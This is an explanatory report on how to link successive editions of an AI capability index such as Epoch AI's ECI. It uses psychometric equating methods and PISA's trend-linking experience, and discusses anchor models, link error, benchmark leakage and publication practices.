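- k = (standard deviation of their old scores) / (standard deviation of their new values)
- a = (mean of their old scores) − k × (mean of their new values)

The multiplier k gives the common models the same spread as before, and the constant a then gives them the same average. Every other model's score C in the new fit becomes a + kC.

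For example, we can treat Ho and colleagues' fit to data from 2023 onwards as the old edition and their fit that adds older scores as the new one.

| AI model | Old edition | New fit | New fit, linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 1.62 | 1.60 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 2.08 | 2.09 |
| o1-high | 2.28 | 2.26 | 2.28 |
| o3-high | 2.51 | 2.48 | 2.51 |
| GPT-5-high | 2.65 | 2.61 | 2.65 |
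| Mean | 2.226 | 2.210 | 2.226 |
| Standard deviation | 0.3671 | 0.3465 | 0.3671 |

The multiplier is 0.3671/0.3465, or 1.059, and the constant is 2.226 − 1.059 × 2.210, or −0.114. A model that appears only in the new fit, with a value of 3.00, would get a linked score of 1.059 × 3.00 − 0.114, or 3.06. The linked values match the old ones closely because these five models kept their relative positions. When models change places, the method matches only their average and spread, so individual scores still move.

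The mean/sigma method gives the same link in both directions, unlike a regression. Its multiplier lies between the slopes of the two possible regressions. For the two ECI editions compared earlier, those slopes were 1.047 and 1.055, and the multiplier is about 1.051.

When mean/sigma uses only two common models, the standard deviation of their scores in each edition is half the distance between them, so the multiplier is the old distance divided by the new one. If the two models stay in the same order, both keep their old scores, as they do under the ECI's rule of fixing two models at 130 and 150. If a refit reversed their order, the ECI's formula would reverse the whole scale, while mean/sigma would keep the scale's direction and swap the two models' scores.

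An error in any one model's value has less effect when the common set is larger. If GPT-5's new value is too high by the equivalent of one point, the two-model rule lowers the score of a model at 174 by 2.2 points. With 20 common models that have the same mean of 140 and standard deviation of 10, the same error lowers it by 0.22 points.

Common benchmarks can link the two scales too, because difficulties convert in the same way as capabilities. The multiplier, k, can also be calculated from the benchmarks' slopes. If their slopes average 3.6 on the new raw scale and 0.15 on the published scale, one raw unit is 3.6/0.15, or 24 points. The mean/mean method uses this ratio for k and then matches the average difficulties.

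Both methods count every common benchmark equally, even one whose difficulty is very uncertain. Van der Linden and Barrett proposed using a weighted average instead. In their simulation, each of 20 shared questions gave its own estimate of the stretch, ranging from 1.11 to 1.50. They weighted each estimate by the inverse square of its standard error, and did the same for the shift.

| Method | Stretch k | Standard error | Shift a | Standard error |
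|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean/sigma | 1.197 | 0.118 | −0.696 | 0.084 |
| Mean/mean | 1.237 | 0.027 | −0.706 | 0.078 |
| Weighted average | 1.226 | 0.026 | −0.684 | 0.023 |

The weighted average became stable with only about five questions. With mean/sigma, adding the eleventh and twelfth questions made the link less precise because their difficulties were poorly estimated. An index could therefore lose accuracy by adding badly measured models or benchmarks to its common set, unless it gives them less weight.

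### Matching response curves

Mean/sigma can also go wrong when two fits describe nearly the same response curve with different difficulties and slopes. Suppose all the AI models tested on a hard benchmark have capabilities between 0 and 1.5. One fit gives the benchmark a difficulty of 4 and a slope of 1, and another gives it 3.6 and 1.15. The expected scores differ by less than 0.7 percentage points anywhere in that range, so it is hard to tell from the data which fit is better.

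Suppose three other benchmarks have a slope of 1 and difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 in both fits. The standard deviation of the four difficulties is 1.87 in the first fit and 1.71 in the second. Mean/sigma would therefore stretch the new scale by 9%, even though the two fits predict almost the same performance for these models.

Two other methods compare expected scores. Both convert the new benchmark parameters using different values of a and k, then compare the resulting curves with the old ones at many levels of capability. The Haebara method minimises the sum of the squared differences between each benchmark's old and new curves. The Stocking–Lord method first adds up the expected scores on all benchmarks, then minimises the squared difference between the old and new totals. In the example, the Haebara method would leave the multiplier within 1% of 1, because three of the four curves already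 match and the fourth nearly does.

If one benchmark's converted curve is five percentage points too high and another's is five points too low, the total is unchanged and the Stocking–Lord method registers no error. Ignoring these offsetting errors makes sense for an exam in which everyone answers every question and only the total matters. An AI model may have a score on only one of the two benchmarks, so Haebara's method probably suits capability indexes better.

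Some psychometricians have reported that curve matching works better than the two simpler methods. Van der Linden and Barrett object that it lets errors in the guessing floor affect the link. This problem matters less for the ECI, which removes guessing from the scores before the fit.

### Refit, freeze or link

The publisher of an index can refit everything for each edition, freeze the old benchmarks' difficulties and slopes and score new models against them, or fit each edition separately and link the results.

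| | Refit everything | Freeze old benchmarks | Fit separately and link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scores | Can all move | Stay the same unless a model gets new results | Stay as published |
| Errors | New data can correct them, but corrections spread to other models | Errors in frozen parameters are permanent and pass to new benchmarks | Each link adds its own error |
| Saturated benchmarks | Still place old models, but say little about new ones | Say little about new models, so new benchmarks must extend the scale | Can drop out if enough common models remain |

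The ECI uses the first method. Van der Linden and Barrett note that fitting all the data together avoids the need for linking in principle, but is not always practical for testing programmes that run continuously. An AI index is small enough to refit in full, since the 264 models and 59 benchmarks that Epoch AI lists could give at most 15,576 results. But the raw scale can still differ between refits, so the ECI also uses its two reference models to link editions.

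Epoch AI uses the second method for its separate scores in mathematics and software engineering. According to *Domain-specific ECI*, it keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates only each AI model's capability, using the model's results in one field. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general score of 160.

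But these scores cannot show whether mathematics is progressing faster than general capability. Suppose mathematical skill rises twice as fast. The general fit has only one capability value per model, so it can match the mathematics results only by making the mathematics benchmarks' slopes twice as steep. Mathematical capability estimated with those slopes then appears to rise at the general pace. Epoch AI therefore warns against using the domain scores for long-term trends, though they can show one-off jumps.

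Freezing the general index would also make its early mistakes permanent. If the frozen difficulty of a hard benchmark is 0.2 raw units too high, the score of an AI model tested only on that benchmark is also 0.2 units too high, or about 4.8 ECI points. The newest benchmarks matter most for leading models, but they are the worst ones to freeze because few models have done well on them yet. When the publisher later adds a benchmark, it has to estimate that benchmark's difficulty from models already scored on the frozen scale, so the error carries over to the new benchmark.

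With the third method, errors build up with each link. Suppose a publisher links a new edition to the previous one every month, and each multiplier has an independent error of 1%. After twelve links, the typical combined error is √12 × 1%, or 3.5%. If the score of 130 stays fixed, this is 1.5 points for a model at 174. If every multiplier is 1% too high, the combined error is 12.7%, or 5.6 points. Linking each edition directly to the first one avoids this buildup, but the common models then become older and weaker relative to the new benchmarks.

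Epoch AI's cybersecurity index resembles the third method. It comes from a separate fit with 34 additional cybersecurity benchmarks, and the two reference models again link the scales. Epoch AI says the cybersecurity index may lag behind updates to the general index, since a correction to one fit does not automatically change the other.

Refitting seems the best choice for a young index, because the estimates for its most important benchmarks are still improving. A publisher that needs stable scores could keep those estimates fixed between annual refits and publish the conversion from old scores to new ones each time.

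### Trend questions in PISA

PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, has the best-documented experience with these problems. It repeats some questions in later cycles and, according to Okubo, fixes the parameters of these trend questions when it scales a new cycle. It first gives each remaining question the same parameters in all countries, then estimates separate parameters for countries where the question behaves differently.

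The relative difficulty of trend questions shifts between editions, so a different choice of questions would have given a different trend. PISA publishes a link error to express this uncertainty. In its simplest form, it is the standard deviation of these shifts divided by the square root of the number of questions. With 25 questions and a standard deviation of 20 PISA points, the link error is 20/5, or 4 points.

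Suppose a country's average falls by 10 points, and sampling of students gives each of its two averages a standard error of 3. Without the link error, the change has a 95% margin of ±8.3 points, so the fall is statistically significant. Adding a link error of 4 points raises the standard error of the change to √(3² + 3² + 4²), or 5.8, and the margin to ±11.4 points, so the fall is no longer significant.

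This kind of link error affects all countries equally, so it cancels when countries are compared. But questions can also be unusually easy or hard in one country. Robitzsch, Lüdtke and colleagues (2020), in *Reanalysis of the German PISA Data*, report that the official link error left out these national differences until 2015 and therefore understated the uncertainty of national trends. PISA has since used a different calculation that can include them.

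In 2015, PISA also switched most countries from paper to computers and replaced a scaling model that gave every question the same slope with one that let slopes differ. Germany's average science score fell from 524 in 2012 to 509 in 2015, and the average across OECD countries fell by 8 points. Robitzsch and colleagues reanalysed the German data from 2000 to 2015 to see whether the changes to the test could explain Germany's fall.

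Robitzsch and colleagues found that the new scaling model did not substantially change PISA's trends, but that the switch to computers could have had a severe effect on them. In a 2014 field test that randomly assigned students to paper or computer, questions were harder on computers overall. PISA tried to correct for this by linking scores only through questions whose difficulty had not changed. But to do so, PISA had to assume that computers had the same effect in every country, which Robitzsch and colleagues say was not verified.

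FFT Education Datalab's *Is PISA fundamentally flawed because of the scaling methodology used* (2019) reports that country results under alternative scaling choices mostly correlate at about 0.99. This supports comparing countries in the same year but provides little evidence about trends, because a correlation stays the same if every country's score falls by ten points. The article also expresses reservations about comparing the 2015 results with those of 2012.

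Robitzsch and colleagues also distinguish two ways of calculating a country's trend. PISA's official trend uses the international question parameters and all the questions in each cycle. The alternative uses national parameters and only the questions that link the cycles. The two can differ considerably if a country does better on the trend questions than on the rest. An AI index could check for a similar effect by recalculating its scores from only the benchmarks that both editions contain. If a developer's models gain two points on all benchmarks but nothing on the common ones, the gain comes from the new benchmarks.

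### What does not carry over to AI

PISA has far more data for each question than an AI index has for each benchmark. The OECD's *PISA 2015 Technical Report* gives a minimum sample of 150 schools per country, whereas the ECI has 264 AI models in total, many of them closely related. Benchmark difficulties are therefore less certain than PISA's question difficulties, and linking editions through a few benchmarks can produce a large error.

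Each of the ECI's "questions" is a whole benchmark. PISA can drop a faulty question and keep many similar ones, but dropping FrontierMath would remove a large share of the evidence about advanced mathematics. A benchmark's contents can also change. Epoch AI lists the original and corrected versions of FrontierMath separately, so each can have its own difficulty and slope. When an AI model has scores on both versions, Epoch AI uses only the new score. This avoids counting nearly the same test twice, but it leaves no model connecting the two versions directly, so the link between them depends on other benchmarks.

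Leaked test material is a more serious problem. If a benchmark's questions and answers get into the training data, the benchmark becomes easier for new AI models but not for old ones. Suppose a model with C = 4 should score 73% on a benchmark with D = 3 and a slope of 1, but scores 88% because of a leak. If the benchmark's parameters are frozen, that result implies C = 5. A refit would partly treat the benchmark as easier for everyone, which would unfairly lower the capability estimates of older models that took it before the leak.

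Developers can also tune their models to particular benchmarks even when nothing has leaked. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. A link that relies on many open-weight models could then have a consistent error, which a larger common set would not average out. PISA's approach to its switch to computers suggests a partial remedy. The publisher could give a compromised benchmark a separate difficulty for the affected models, but would need to know which models those are.

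Van der Linden and Barrett doubt that people can answer the same questions twice independently, because they remember the questions from the first time. An AI model with fixed weights and no stored memory doesn't have this problem, so an index can keep a set of open-weight models and run all of them on every new benchmark.

### Finding an anchor that has moved

A publisher should check whether the common models still agree before relying on them. Suppose five models had old scores of 120, 130, 140, 150 and 160, and a refit gives them raw values (C) of 0, 1, 2, 3.5 and 4. The conversion 120 + 10C reproduces every old score except the fourth model's, which rises from 150 to 155. The table shows each model's change from its old score after three different mean/sigma links.

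| Old score | New raw value | All five in the link | Without the fourth | Without the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0 | +0.2 | 0 | +0.9 |
| 130 | 1 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 140 | 2 | −0.9 | 0 | −1.8 |
| 150 | 3.5 | +3.2 | +5.0 | +1.2 |
| 160 | 4 | −2.0 | 0 | −4.5 |

When all five models are in the link, part of the fourth model's rise shows up as a fall in the fifth. Leaving out each model in turn helps to find the source. When the fifth is left out, its change of −4.5 looks almost as suspicious as the fourth's, but the scores of the other four models still disagree. The remaining scores agree perfectly only when the fourth is left out. Real data contain noise, so the publisher also has to compare each change with its uncertainty.

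This check needs at least three common models. With two, both changes are always zero, so Epoch AI can't tell from the ECI's two reference models alone whether one of them has moved. It would have to compare them with other models that appear in both editions.

An anchor model whose score changes a lot should be dropped from the link only if the change has a cause, such as a corrected bug or a different reasoning setting, that makes the new score a different measurement. Without such a cause, the change may be ordinary noise, which the other anchors also contain. Robitzsch and colleagues cite simulations in which country differences in question difficulty followed a bell curve. In those simulations, dropping the questions with large differences made the trend estimates less precise than keeping them all.

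Dropping anchors until the trend looks smooth is worse, because the result then depends on what the publisher expected. Suppose nine anchors have shifted by −4, −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. The shifts average zero, so the new edition needs no adjustment. A publisher who thinks the latest trend looks too flat might drop the three anchors that rose most. The other six shifts average −1.5, so the link would raise every score in the new edition by 1.5 points. The calculated link error would fall from 0.86 to 0.70, because the remaining shifts vary less. The publisher can guard against this by setting the rule for dropping anchors in advance and publishing the trend with and without them.

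### Practices and their costs

Several practices would make revisions easier to follow, and Epoch AI already uses some of them.

| Practice | Main cost | Epoch AI's current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Dated, archived editions | Keeping the data, settings and code for every edition | Public code, and score tables in some analyses |
| Overlap tables | An extra comparison for each edition | Not part of its documented method |
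| A named anchor set | Testing old models on new benchmarks | Two named models, which it may revisit |
| Intervals for differences | Publishing the draws or a comparison tool | The Bayesian fit provides the necessary draws |
| A separate entry for each benchmark version | Fewer results per version | Yes, for FrontierMath |

An archived edition should contain the benchmark results as well as the final scores, so that others can repeat the fit. Epoch AI links to a public code repository in its *Overview*, and its analysis of the frontier trend preserves the scores and intervals of the models listed there. But Epoch AI generates its list of included benchmarks from the current configuration, so someone looking up an older score can't tell from the list which benchmarks contributed to that score. PISA publishes all its data, which made the reanalysis of the German trends possible.

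An overlap table would list the old and new scores of every AI model in both editions, along with a, k and the change in each model's score that a and k don't account for. A journalist could then see whether a model rose because of its own results or because the whole scale stretched. Publishing the table takes little work, but it draws attention to revisions that readers would otherwise miss.

The anchor set costs more. Twenty open-weight models of different strengths would reduce the influence of any one of them, and the publisher could keep testing them after their developers stopped supporting them. The publisher would have to add stronger models regularly, since any fixed set falls behind the frontier. Each new model should first appear in at least one edition as an ordinary, non-anchor model, so that it enters the set with a score on the existing scale.

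Readers need the draws to compute intervals for differences between scores. These would be easy to publish, since four runs of 1,000 draws for 264 models contain only about a million numbers. But comparing scores from different editions also requires the uncertainty in the link between their scales, which the draws from one fit do not include.

Running the old and new methods on the same data after a change also takes little work. For the ECI's switch to a Bayesian fit, the comparison would take one extra least-squares fit to the November table. PISA's randomised field test in 2014 had the same purpose but took far more work, because thousands of students had to take the test.
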